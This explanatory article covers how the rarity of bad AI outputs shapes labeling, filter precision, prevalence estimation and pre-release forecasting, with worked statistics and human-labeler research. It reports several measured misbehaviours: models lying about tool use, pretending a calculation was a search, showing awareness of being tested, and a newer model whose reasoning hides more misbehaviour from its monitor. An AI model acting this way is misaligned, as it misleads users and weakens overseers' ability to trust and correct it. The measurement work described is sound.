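# How the rate of bad outputs should shape labeling and filter design for AI models

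## What the rate of bad outputs is and why it decides the labeling strategy

Developers of generative AI models commonly pair the model that writes the outputs, called the generator, with a second model that checks them, called the filter. The filter is a classifier that scores how likely each output is to be bad, and the system blocks, regenerates or sends to a reviewer every output that scores above a threshold. The developer decides what counts as bad, which may be sexual content, an invented fact, or a claim to have finished work that the model never did.

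To build a filter, a developer trains a classifier on outputs that a person, or a trustworthy but expensive AI judge, has labeled positive (bad) or negative (harmless). The filter is useful because labels cost money, since a developer who could afford the trusted judgment on every output would use that instead. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) had a generator write the next sentence of a piece of fan fiction and paid contractors to judge whether anybody was injured in it. They trained a classifier on about 166,000 of those judgments, and it rejected suspect sentences until the generator wrote one that passed. The same kind of labels can also be used to train the generator itself to fail less often.

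Someone has to choose which outputs the labelers see. If the generator fails once in twenty outputs, choosing at random works well. If it fails once in a million, a developer could label tens of thousands of random outputs and never see a failure.

### A rate always belongs to a set of inputs

The base rate, or prevalence, is the share of a generator's outputs that are bad in a stated way on a stated distribution of inputs. People tend to leave out the input distribution, but the rate means little without it.

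*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues) reports rates of bad outputs for OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Thinking on two kinds of input. In ordinary ChatGPT traffic, 63 of every 100,000 assistant turns (0.063%) contained harassment. On "Challenging Prompts", a set of real user prompts that had made models misbehave before, the harassment rate was 21%, more than 300 times as high. The ratio between the two rates differs by type of content, so no fixed factor converts one into the other. Sexual content was more common than harassment in ordinary traffic (110 per 100,000 turns) but much less common on the Challenging Prompts (6.7%). Extremist content occurred 4.6 times per 100,000 turns in ordinary traffic and had a rate of 0.0% on the Challenging Prompts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that error rates on test sets of this type do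 not represent average production traffic.

Rates also differ widely between types of failure in a single model. In the same traffic, GPT-5.4 Thinking fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 turns and produced disallowed self-harm content in 3.7. A developer therefore needs a separate labeling strategy for each type of failure.

### Three failures on one budget

Suppose a developer can run a cheap classifier over N = 1,000,000 outputs (the scoring budget) and pay for trusted labels on n = 20,000 of them (the labeling budget). The outputs are on-policy samples, meaning that they come from the current generator in the proportions in which it produces them. A gap of this size between the budgets is realistic. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang et al., 2023) describes tests of an OpenAI moderation system in which each round scored 500,000 samples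 of production traffic and labeled about 2,000.

The generator fails in three ways, at base rates of 5%, 0.1% and one in a million. The 0.1% failure is about as common as sexual content from GPT-5.4 Thinking. Even the one-in-a-million failure may be worth worrying about, because a service that returns a billion outputs a day would produce a thousand of them.

If p is the base rate, a random sample of n outputs contains np bad ones on average, and the whole scored pool of N outputs contains Np.

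| Base rate (p) | Bad outputs expected among 20,000 random labels (np) | Bad outputs expected among 1,000,000 scored (Np) | Source of examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1,000 | 50,000 | Random labeling |
| 0.1% | 20 | 1,000 | A classifier chooses what to label |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.02 | 1 | Another distribution |

When 5% of outputs are bad, labeling a random sample is enough. A random sample of 20,000 outputs would contain about 1,000 bad ones, in roughly the mix users would encounter. The same labels also give an unbiased estimate of the rate of bad outputs, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size.

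At 0.1%, random labeling spends 19,980 labels on harmless outputs to find 20 bad ones, though the pool of a million scored outputs contains about a thousand. Active learning finds more of them by using a classifier's scores to choose which unlabeled examples people label next. If even a crude classifier flags 19,500 outputs, including half of the thousand bad ones, labeling everything it flags yields 500 positives, 25 times as many as random labeling for about the same money. Markov and colleagues measured gains of about this size. Self-harm content made up 0.09% of the samples selected at random and 1.85% of those selected by their active-learning strategy, or about 2 versus 37 examples in a batch of 2,000.

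At one in a million, Np is small, so better selection can't help. There is a 98% chance that 20,000 random labels contain no positives. A perfect classifier would find about one in the whole pool, and 37% of the time there would be none. People or other models have to write the examples, or somebody has to change the inputs until the failure is common enough to collect. Williams and colleagues describe the same limit in their own method, which has the new model answer a large sample of real past conversations before release. They note that a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to turn up in a million. (The chance is a little under 10%.) OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a summary of the same work, says the method is practical only for failures that happen at least once in 200,000 messages. For rarer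 failures it points to adversarial evaluation and red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to make the model fail.

This progression predates chatbots. Attenberg and Provost (2009), in *Toward optimal allocation of human resources for active learning*, wanted to keep advertisements off web pages with hate speech, pornography and similar content, where base rates ran from one in 10,000 to one in 10 million. Random labeling on any reasonable budget would rarely find a positive, and in the most extreme cases active learning "simply finds no minority-class examples". They proposed paying people to look for bad pages with a search engine. The evidence for the most extreme cases is weaker than their wording suggests. Their data sets had nominal imbalances between 20 to 1 and 200 to 1, and they simulated the human searcher by drawing positives at random from pages that already had labels,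 whereas a real searcher would find the obvious cases first. Still, *Exemplar Guided Active Learning* (2020) also warns that under extreme imbalance, standard active learning can use up its labeling budget before it finds one example of the rare class.

### Where the borders blur

The np and Np rule helps put the work in order, but no exact number separates "large" from "small". The number of positives needed depends on how many forms the failure takes. Twenty might be plenty if it always takes the same form, while a thousand might be too few if it takes hundreds.

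The rate at which random sampling becomes impractical also depends on the labeling budget. In *Active Learning for Finding a Needle in a Haystack*, Silcock and Löwe (2026) consider a class that makes up 1% of a collection of documents. Labeling 1,000 random documents yields about ten examples of the class, so they call random sampling prohibitively expensive. Labeling 20,000 yields about 200, which might be enough for a developer.

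Active learning is also hard to start, because the classifier can't rank outputs by a failure that is missing from its training data. It needs a starting set that includes positives. Silcock and Löwe gave each method they tested 50. Finding 50 at random takes about 5,000 labels at a base rate of 1% and about 50,000 at 0.1%, which is more than the developer's entire budget. In practice, people begin with a keyword search or invented examples, as they would for the rarest failures. But a keyword search mostly finds the kind of failure that its keywords describe. Attenberg and Provost, whose methods ran in a commercial rating system, found a mixture of human search and active learning preferable to either alone.

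A failure's rate also changes over time. If training on the first thousand positives works, a 5% failure may become a 0.1% failure, and random labeling, which worked well in the first round, is no longer worth the effort.

### How much a flag is worth

Base rates matter again once the filter exists. Three quantities describe how well it works. Recall is the share of bad outputs that it catches. The false positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are bad, and it's what a reviewer reading the flagged outputs will notice.

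Recall and the false positive rate each concern only one class of output, so neither depends directly on how common the bad class is. Precision mixes the two. Among all outputs, the share that is both bad and flagged is p × recall. The share that is harmless and flagged anyway is (1 − p) × false positive rate. Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a cause once the evidence is in, divides the bad flags by all the flags:

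precision = (p × recall) / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

Take a filter with 99% recall and a 1% false positive rate, which sounds excellent, and run it over the million outputs.

| Base rate | Bad outputs flagged | Harmless outputs flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 49,500 | 9,500 | 84% |
| 0.1% | 990 | 9,990 | 9% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 1 | 10,000 | 0.01% |

The filter is equally good in all three rows. The number of bad outputs it could catch changes, but the harmless outputs produce about ten thousand false flags in each row.

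Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, made this argument early, about software that watches computer networks for break-ins. The fallacy is ignoring the base rate when judging what a positive result means. Axelsson imagined a small installation that logs a million records a day, of which 20 belong to intrusions. Even if a detector caught every intrusion, only about two thirds of its alarms would be real at a false alarm rate of one in 100,000. At one in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, and Axelsson expected the security officer to stop paying attention. The traffic figures were assumptions, but their exact values don't change the conclusion that the false alarm rate limits how useful a detector of rare events can be.

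When recall is high, precision reaches one half only if the false positive rate falls to about the base rate. For the 0.1% failure, lowering recall from 99% to 70% reduces precision only from 9% to 6.5%, while cutting the false positive rate from 1% to 0.1% raises it from 9% to 50%. The same calculation applies to labeling, whether the labeler is a person or a model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) gives the example of a language model labeling content at a prevalence of 0.1%, where a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of its positive labels wrong.

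Precision also limits what a developer can gain by scoring more outputs. A billion outputs would contain about a thousand of the one-in-a-million failures, so Np would no longer be small. But the filter above would flag about ten million outputs, and a developer who labeled 20,000 of them at random would find about two failures. Labeling only the highest-scoring outputs would find more, but how many more depends on how well the classifier separates bad outputs from good ones at the top of its score range.

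Published test results tend to hide the effect of the base rate, because test sets contain far more bad examples than real traffic does. Abbasi, Núñez V. and Shahraki (2026), in *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, audited eleven evaluations of systems that detect AI agents hijacked by planted instructions or otherwise behaving abnormally. Attacks or anomalies made up between 16% and 86% of the test samples, and no evaluation varied the share. One of their own detectors had an AUROC of 0.879, meaning it scored a random attacked session above a random clean one about 88% of the time. AUROC doesn't change with the base rate, but when 2% of sessions were attacked, the detector's precision was only 7.6%, or about 12 false alerts for each true one. At the same threshold, its precision would have been about 80% on a test set split evenly between attacked and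 clean sessions.

They also found that precision ranged from 3.9% to 11.7% when they changed only the mix of clean sessions, by including more or fewer hard negatives (harmless examples that closely resemble harmful ones). The formula leaves out this dependence of the false positive rate on the inputs. A rate measured on easy harmless examples therefore won't carry over to a deployment full of difficult ones.

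Low precision is sometimes acceptable in a filter. At the threshold that Ziegler and colleagues chose, their baseline classifier missed 2 of 2,447 injurious sentences and rejected about a quarter of the harmless ones. With a base rate of 2.4%, that works out to a precision of about 9%, so about ten of every eleven rejections were mistakes. These mistakes hardly mattered because each one only required another draw from the generator. In blind comparisons, raters preferred the filtered sentences 49.3% of the time, where 50% would mean no loss of quality. The same filter would have been unusable if a human had needed to review every rejection.

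### Why accuracy misleads

Accuracy, the share of all outputs that a filter classifies correctly, is the most familiar measure of a classifier, but it is nearly useless for rare failures. If 0.1% of outputs are bad, a filter that never flags anything is right 99.9% of the time. A filter that catches 99% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones is right 99% of the time. The filter that flags nothing has higher accuracy, even though it misses every bad output, because it never wrongly flags a harmless one.

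The F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number, gives the do-nothing filter no credit, but it still depends on the base rate because precision does. A filter that catches 99% of bad outputs and wrongly flags 1% of good ones has an F1 of 0.99 on a test set that is half bad and about 0.17 at a base rate of 0.1%. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) concludes that F1 on a benchmark is a poor guide to behavior in deployment, and instead limits the false positive rate based on how many cases reviewers have time to read.

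When bad outputs are rare, checks on the labelers can also mislead. Markov and colleagues first considered auditing a random sample of labels and counting how often an auditor agreed with the annotators. Because nearly every sample was harmless, agreement could be arbitrarily high even if the annotators missed the bad ones. They instead audited samples that the annotators had marked as undesired or that the model rated as probably undesired, and computed F1 on those.

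## Measuring the rate from real traffic

The most direct way to measure a failure's base rate is to draw outputs uniformly at random from real traffic, get a trusted label for each one, and divide the number of bad outputs by the sample size. User complaints and outputs flagged by an existing filter can't serve as the sample, because some outputs are more likely than others to be included. Turns from the same conversation tend to fail together, so taking many turns from a few conversations gives a less precise estimate than taking the same number of turns from separate conversations.

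The estimate needs a confidence interval. When failures are rare, the interval's relative width depends on the number of bad outputs in the sample, k, and the 95% margin is roughly 2/√k of the estimate. With 20,000 random labels, the interval for the 5% failure from the earlier example runs from 4.7% to 5.3%, and the interval for the 0.1% failure runs from 0.06% to 0.15%. The second interval is narrow enough for choosing a labeling strategy, but too wide to show whether a fix had cut the rate by a third.

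### When the sample contains no failures

A sample with no failures gives an estimate of zero, but the true rate may be higher. If the rate is p, the chance that m independent outputs are all harmless is (1 − p)^m. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* gives the exact solution, 1 − 0.05^(1/m). Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/m, known as the rule of three.

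With 20,000 clean samples, the developer can therefore rule out rates above about 0.015%, or one in 6,700. A bound of one in 100,000 requires 300,000 clean samples, and a bound of one in a million requires three million. A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7/m, so a developer who finds one needs about 470,000 samples for a bound of one in 100,000.

Medical researchers use the same rule for side effects that never occurred in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The rule gives only an upper bound, which may be far above the true rate in a small sample.

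The rule also assumes that the labeler would have noticed a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a "zero events" result to ask how thoroughly anyone looked. If a grader catches only a share r of bad outputs, the bound becomes 3/(r × m). *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that detected about a fifth of the failure patterns in a deployed transaction agent. With 20% recall, 300,000 unflagged outputs would give a bound of 5 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 100,000. If nobody has measured the judge's recall, zero flags give no bound on the rate of bad outputs.

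### Stratified sampling by classifier score

A classifier can reduce the number of labels needed, even if it's too inaccurate to supply labels itself. The developer uses the classifier to score a large pool of outputs, divides the pool into groups (strata) by score, and labels a random sample from each group, sampling the high-scoring group more heavily. Each labeled output is then weighted by the inverse of its chance of selection, which removes the bias from oversampling high scores. This is a simple form of importance sampling.

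Suppose a million outputs contain 1,000 bad ones, and a fairly good classifier places 900 of them in its top 2%. The developer splits 20,000 labels evenly between the top 2% and the rest. A typical result would be:

| Score group | Outputs | Labeled | Weight | Bad outputs found | Bad outputs estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 2% | 20,000 | 10,000 | 2 | 450 | 900 |
| Remaining 98% | 980,000 | 10,000 | 98 | 1 | 98 |
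| Total | 1,000,000 | 20,000 | | 451 | 998 |

The estimated rate is 998 in a million, or about 0.1%. Without the weights, it would be 451 in 20,000, or about 2.3%, which is more than 20 times too high. The standard error (the typical size of the sampling error) is about 100 bad outputs per million, compared with about 220 for 20,000 labels drawn uniformly. Uniform sampling would need more than 80,000 labels to reach the same standard error.

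Nearly all of the remaining error comes from the low-scoring group. Each bad output found there adds 98 to the estimate, so finding none or two instead of one would change the estimate by a tenth. If the developer skipped this group to save money, the estimate would leave out the failures that the classifier misses.

The standard error depends heavily on those misses. If a weaker classifier places only half of the bad outputs in its top 2%, the same split of labels finds about 255 bad outputs, compared with 20 from uniform sampling, but the standard error is still about 220. The extra positives are useful for training but don't make the estimate more precise. Moving most of the labels to the low-scoring group would reduce the error to about 175.

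*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system of this type that has run daily at Pinterest for over a year. An item's chance of selection rises smoothly with its number of views and its risk score, rather than depending on a fixed group. A small constant keeps every item's chance above zero. In three policy areas, using the scores raised the share of violating items in the labeled sample by 6 to 11 times.

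Dobi and colleagues also simulated sampling that depends more strongly on the score. Making the chance of selection proportional to the score narrowed the interval by about 46%. Making it proportional to the fourth power of the score produced an interval 2.9 times as wide as that, even though a fifth of the sampled items were violations, because a few items with enormous weights dominated the estimate. Severely degrading the scores to simulate an outdated classifier did less damage. The interval widened by 63%, but the estimate stayed within 0.3% of the truth.

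### Correcting for an imperfect grader

Few developers can pay people to label hundreds of thousands of outputs, so a language model usually grades them. Human labels contain errors too, but here they serve as the ground truth for measuring the grader's accuracy.

Let r be the grader's recall and f its false positive rate. The share of outputs that it flags is

flagged share = r × p + f × (1 − p)

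and solving for p gives the Rogan–Gladen formula, which two epidemiologists published in 1978 for disease screening:

p = (flagged share − f) / (r − f)

*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends correcting an AI judge's measured rate for its recall (r) and false positive rate (f), both estimated from a calibration set that people have also labeled. The paper shows that an uncorrected judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. With 90% recall and a 1% false positive rate, the judge overstates rates below about 9% and understates rates above that.

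The formula works well for common failures. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (2026), a survey of security vulnerabilities in add-on skills for AI agents, applies it to a classifier that flagged 26.1% of skills. The classifier had a recall of 82.5% and a false positive rate of 5.8%. The corrected rate is 26.5%, close to the flagged rate because the misses and false alarms nearly cancel.

The formula becomes unreliable when the false positive rate exceeds the base rate. Suppose a grader has 90% recall and an actual false positive rate of 1%, and the developer estimates the false positive rate from 2,000 harmless outputs, of which the grader flags 20. The 95% interval for the false positive rate then runs from 0.61% to 1.54%. The last column shows the formula's results at the two ends of that interval, assuming that recall is known exactly and the graded sample is unlimited.

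| True base rate | Share flagged | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5.45% | 4.4% to 5.4% |
| 0.1% | 1.09% | −0.5% to 0.5% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.00% | −0.6% to 0.4% |

For the 0.1% failure, the corrected rate could be five times the true rate, or negative. The formula is still correct, but it subtracts two nearly equal numbers, and a small error in f is as large as the rate itself.

More calibration labels would help, but the developer could better use them to measure the base rate directly. Estimating f from m trusted labels gives an error of about √(f/m), while measuring the base rate p with the same labels gives an error of about √(p/m). When f is larger than p, correcting the grader therefore takes more trusted labels than measuring the base rate directly to the same precision. In this example, the correction would need about 250,000 labeled harmless outputs to match the precision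 of 20,000 trusted labels on random outputs.

Another family of methods starts from the rate in the human-labeled sample and uses the grader only to reduce the noise in that estimate. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) describes one such method, PPI++, which can give a poor grader little weight. This avoids the absurd estimates, but in the 0.1% example it would cut the variance by only about 7%. The grader is more useful for stratifying the sample. It flags about 10,900 of a million outputs, including 900 of the 1,000 bad ones, so people can check most of the flagged outputs and use their remaining labels on the outputs it passed.

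A calibration set can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan–Gladen estimate remains unbiased when the mix of good and bad outputs changes, as long as recall and the false positive rate stay the same. But a new model may produce harmless outputs that are harder to judge, which would change the false positive rate. Dobi and colleagues therefore keep drawing validation items from the same daily sample they use to measure the rate of bad items.

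### Forecasting the rate before release

All of this requires traffic from the model being measured, and an unreleased model has none. OpenAI's deployment simulation reuses the previous model's traffic instead. Williams and colleagues draw user turns uniformly at random from recent ChatGPT conversations, keep each conversation up to that point, and have the candidate model write the next response. They use an automated audit to find new kinds of failure and AI graders to count the known kinds. After release, they run the same graders on real traffic to check the forecasts made before release.

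The study used about 1.3 million conversations with four GPT-5-series models between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers forecast the rates of 20 categories of failure, 11 covering disallowed content and nine covering misaligned or test-aware behavior. They revised the forecasts after the model's release but before seeing the outcomes. The sample excluded business customers, API traffic, conversations with attachments, and users who had opted out of data use, so the rates describe only part of OpenAI's traffic.

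Using real conversations also makes the test harder for a model to recognize. When asked whether a transcript came from a test, GPT-5.2 answered yes for 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of simulated ones and at least 98.9% of transcripts from each conventional test suite.

The simulation did best at predicting whether a rate would rise or fall. Williams and colleagues compared it with Challenging Prompts, OpenAI's set of difficult user prompts, in nine categories of disallowed content over three releases. In 13 cases the real rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5. The simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them (92%) and Challenging Prompts in seven (54%). Three of the six misses for Challenging Prompts were in extremism, where every model scored 0.0%, so the set could not show a change. The gap is narrower when smaller changes are included, with the simulation correct in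 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16.

The simulation did not beat the much simpler forecast that GPT-5.4 would fail as often as GPT-5.2. The simulation was closer in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score, based on how probable each forecast made the observed counts, was slightly worse (p = 0.66). It did better in eight of the 11 categories where the failure rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, but a developer can't know beforehand which categories those will be.

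A few categories show how uneven the forecasts were. The rates are per 100,000 assistant turns.

| Failure | GPT-5.2's rate | Simulated forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4's realized rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation predicted the tripling in lies about tools, which a forecast based on the previous model's rate would have missed. Its worst forecast was about 21 times too low, for calculator hacking, where a model uses its browser tool as a calculator while behaving as if it had run a search. The median error across all the forecasts was a factor of 1.5, according to OpenAI.

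To find the cause, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. Because the model and the conversations were the same, any remaining difference had to come from the simulated environment. Most of the largest errors came from this source, and without them the worst error would have been a factor of about 2.5. The team says it has since fixed the suspected fault in its sampling software, which is encouraging.

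The forecast and the outcome relied on the same graders, so their agreement does not show that the graders are accurate. With a false positive rate of only three in 100,000, most of the self-harm cases the graders counted in GPT-5.4's traffic would be false alarms.

### Failures that nobody has named yet

A grader can count only the failures it has instructions for. For new kinds of failure, Williams and colleagues set a detection threshold of about 0.003%. They assumed they would notice any new failure that appeared at least ten times in their audit of about 700,000 conversations, and that there would be no more than ten new kinds. At the threshold rate, a failure appears about 20 times on average and has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. The rule of three requires only three expected occurrences because it assumes the labeler will recognize a single case.

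The audit found no new kind of failure in GPT-5.4's traffic, but it is less certain that it would have noticed one. It would have caught calculator hacking in a simulated release of GPT-5.1, but that failure was fairly common, and this was the only such test.

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) bound the total chance that the next output contains a failure unlike any seen so far, without guessing how many new kinds there are. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this chance is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Seven such kinds in 10,000 sessions would suggest a 0.07% chance that the next session reveals another new kind. An ordinary bound on this chance loses its guarantee if the developer keeps checking and stops as soon as the number looks good. Li and colleagues' bound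 remains valid under repeated checks, and on records of real coding sessions it was tighter than the Good–Turing bounds they compared it with.

### Coding agents and outside evaluators

Agents are harder to simulate because their next step depends on files, websites and other tools that have changed since the original conversation. OpenAI has another model imitate the tools' responses. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports the results of replaying 54,218 internal coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra received 34 flags for serious misaligned behavior (0.063%) and Sol received 73 (0.135%).

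The difference is too large to be due to chance, but there are two reasons for caution. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. The monitor also judged misbehavior from the model's written reasoning, and OpenAI found that Astra's reasoning reveals less about its misbehavior than Sol's does. Some of the drop in flags could therefore be due to the monitor missing more misbehavior.

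Outside evaluators can't access private traffic, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024 in exchange for free use of older OpenAI models. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models rewrite the last response in about 100,000 of these conversations. By the rule of three, a failure that occurs in 0.003% of responses has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in a sample of that size.

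The estimates were less accurate than with private data but still informative. Across three models, Williams and colleagues found that they were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT traffic. Estimates from WildChat were right about which of two models would fail less often in 63.9% of comparisons. Outsiders also usually can't read a model's private reasoning. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behavior from a factor of 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

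WildChat is a poor guide to agents. Sheahan and Carroll found errors about 37 times as large in the six categories most closely tied to tool use and long tasks as in the other categories. This is unsurprising, since about two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user turns.

### Why difficult prompts give the wrong rate

The overall failure rate is an average over all kinds of input, weighted by how often each occurs. A set of deliberately difficult prompts contains them in different proportions.

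Suppose one prompt in 1,000 is difficult. An old model fails on 20% of the difficult prompts and on one in 100,000 of the rest, for an overall rate of 0.021%. A new model fails on 10% of the difficult prompts and on one in 1,000 of the rest. Its overall rate is about 0.11%, roughly five times the old model's, even though it fails half as often on the difficult prompts.

In OpenAI's data, failures involving violent wrongdoing rose from 1.8% to 4.1% on the difficult prompts between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1, but fell from 35.2 to 19.7 per 100,000 turns in traffic. Williams and colleagues also tried to predict traffic rates from difficult-prompt scores by fitting the relationship in earlier models. For non-violent wrongdoing, GPT-5.4 had a 0.0% failure rate on the difficult prompts, and the fit predicted 0.7 failures per 100,000 turns in traffic, but the actual rate was 11.4.

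The way testers choose the prompts also favors newer models. A test set built from an old model's failures covers that model's weak points but may miss all of the new model's. Similarly, OpenAI expected earlier models to do worse on its jailbreak tests because the attacks were designed to defeat those models.

Difficult prompts are still better than traffic samples for testing for severe failures that are too rare to appear in a sample, and for checking that a known weakness stays fixed. They also allow models to be compared using fewer outputs. If a fix halves a 20% failure rate, 300 difficult prompts per model would produce about 60 failures before the fix and 30 after. Getting the same counts from ordinary traffic at a base rate of 0.1% would take 60,000 outputs from each model.

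## Getting accurate labels when almost every output is harmless

A low base rate reduces the precision of human labels, just as it reduces the precision of a filter. Suppose a labeler catches 95% of bad outputs and wrongly marks 0.5% of harmless ones as bad. In a random sample of 20,000 outputs with a base rate of 0.1%, the labeler marks 19 of the 20 bad outputs and about 100 of the 19,980 harmless ones. Only 16% of the outputs labeled bad are actually bad.

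If 5% of outputs were bad, 91% of the same labeler's "bad" labels would be right. So a team that has only worked on common failures may not realize that its labelers aren't accurate enough for rare ones.

Letting a classifier choose which outputs to label reduces the problem. If 500 of 19,500 selected outputs are bad, the same error rates give 475 correct "bad" labels and 95 wrong ones, so 83% of the "bad" labels are correct. The real figure would probably be lower, because the harmless outputs a classifier selects tend to resemble bad ones and are easier to mislabel.

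Wrong labels also make good filters look bad. *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (2025) scores a perfect diagnostic model against imperfect labels. When 10% of patients had the disease and the labels were wrong for 10% of the healthy patients, the model appeared to catch only about 53% of cases. Nearly half of the patients labeled sick were healthy, and the model's correct answers for them were counted as misses. With the labeler above and a base rate of 0.1%, a perfect filter would appear to have a recall of 16%.

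### People miss what they rarely see

So far we have treated the labeler's error rates as fixed, but people miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. Psychologists call this the prevalence effect. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for targets in a task similar to screening luggage. Participants missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, 16% when a tenth did, and 30% when about one in a hundred did.

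People can miss even rarer targets much more often. Mitroff and Biggs's *The Ultra-Rare-Item Effect* analyzed millions of searches in a smartphone game about airport security. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. Detection depended on how often each particular item appeared, so labelers who see plenty of bad outputs may still miss an unusual form of the failure.

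Experience doesn't seem to solve the problem. *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study by Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe in which specialists missed 30% of cancers in a clinical setting but only 12% of the same cancers when cancer was common.

When targets are rare, people might miss more of them because they become worse at telling targets from other items, or because they demand more evidence before reporting one. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found strong evidence for the second reason. Rarity shifted people's decision threshold by about 1.8 standard deviations and had no reliable effect on their ability to tell the items apart. The true shift may be smaller, because small studies tended to report the largest effects, which can be a sign of publication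 bias. Lapses of attention may matter too. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, attribute most of the misses to them.

Demanding more evidence before marking an output bad is reasonable if the goal is to make as few mistakes as possible, since nearly every output is harmless. But for a developer collecting rare bad outputs, a miss is worse than a false alarm. A second labeler can quickly recheck the few outputs marked bad, while a missed one is hard to find among thousands of harmless outputs.

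Ordinary feedback can make this bias worse. Caruso and colleagues found that people shifted further toward answering "no target" when they learned after each item whether they had been right, probably because nearly all of the feedback confirmed that answer. In some categorization experiments without feedback, people drifted the other way and counted more borderline items as positive. Most of this research uses images, so it's hard to know which way people labeling text will drift, and a developer has to measure it.

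### A field experiment on rare-event labeling

In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) tested whether a labeling platform could counteract the prevalence effect. Labelers judged whether an image of a white blood cell showed a blast, which is a cancerous cell.

They began with data from an earlier study of university students. When 10% of the images showed blasts, the students missed 51% of them, and a majority vote of seven students missed even more. Voting corrects errors only if each voter is right more often than wrong. If every labeler independently catches a share r of the bad items, a majority of three catches

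r³ + 3r²(1 − r)

If each labeler independently catches 70% of bad outputs, a majority vote of three catches 78%. If each catches only 40%, a majority of three catches 35% and a majority of seven catches 29%. When each labeler misses most bad outputs, a developer might think more labelers are needed, but adding them to a majority vote means it catches even fewer.

The new experiment took place on DiagnosUs, a platform where people compete for small cash prizes by labeling medical images. The 290 participants each judged at least 200 images. They received no feedback on two thirds of the images, which stood in for the unlabeled data a client would want labeled. In every condition, 20% of these showed blasts. The remaining third were feedback images, for which participants saw the correct answer after responding. Their answers on the feedback images determined who won the prizes.

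The experiment varied the share of feedback images that showed blasts (20% or 50%) and how participants answered (yes or no, or a slider for the probability of a blast). This made four groups of 67 to 75 people. Balanced feedback, with 50% blasts, raised the share of blasts among all the images participants saw from 20% to 30%.

With 20% feedback, individuals missed about 35% to 40% of blasts and wrongly flagged 10% to 15% of the other cells. Balanced feedback reduced the misses and increased the false alarms, so the two error rates were much closer. The same happened when the researchers combined nine people's answers into one label.

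Asking people for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers made little difference to individual errors, but it made the combined labels more accurate. With 20% feedback, combining nine yes-or-no answers missed 28% of blasts, and averaging nine probabilities missed far fewer. A yes-or-no vote doesn't record how sure each person is. If five people put the chance of a blast at 40% and four put it at 90%, the vote is five to four against, but the average is 62%.

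The researchers then recalibrated the probabilities, using the feedback images to learn how far the answers were from the truth. For a probability p, the log-odds are ln(p / (1 − p)), and the correction is

new log-odds = α × old log-odds + β

Here β raises or lowers every probability, and α makes the probabilities more or less extreme. With α = 1 and β = 1, for example, a probability of 35% becomes 59%, which turns a "no" into a "yes".

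In the 20% condition, recalibrating each person's answers separately raised the individual miss rate to about 60%. Epping and colleagues suggest that each person had seen too few feedback images for a stable correction. Recalibrating the average of nine people's answers worked much better. In one set of averages, about three quarters of the images rated between 29% and 43% were blasts, so shifting those ratings upward corrected many misses while adding relatively few false alarms. The final labels, which had gone through both corrections, missed about 9% of blasts and had a false alarm rate of about 3%. The researchers don't report results for the group correction alone, so the individual step may have been unnecessary.

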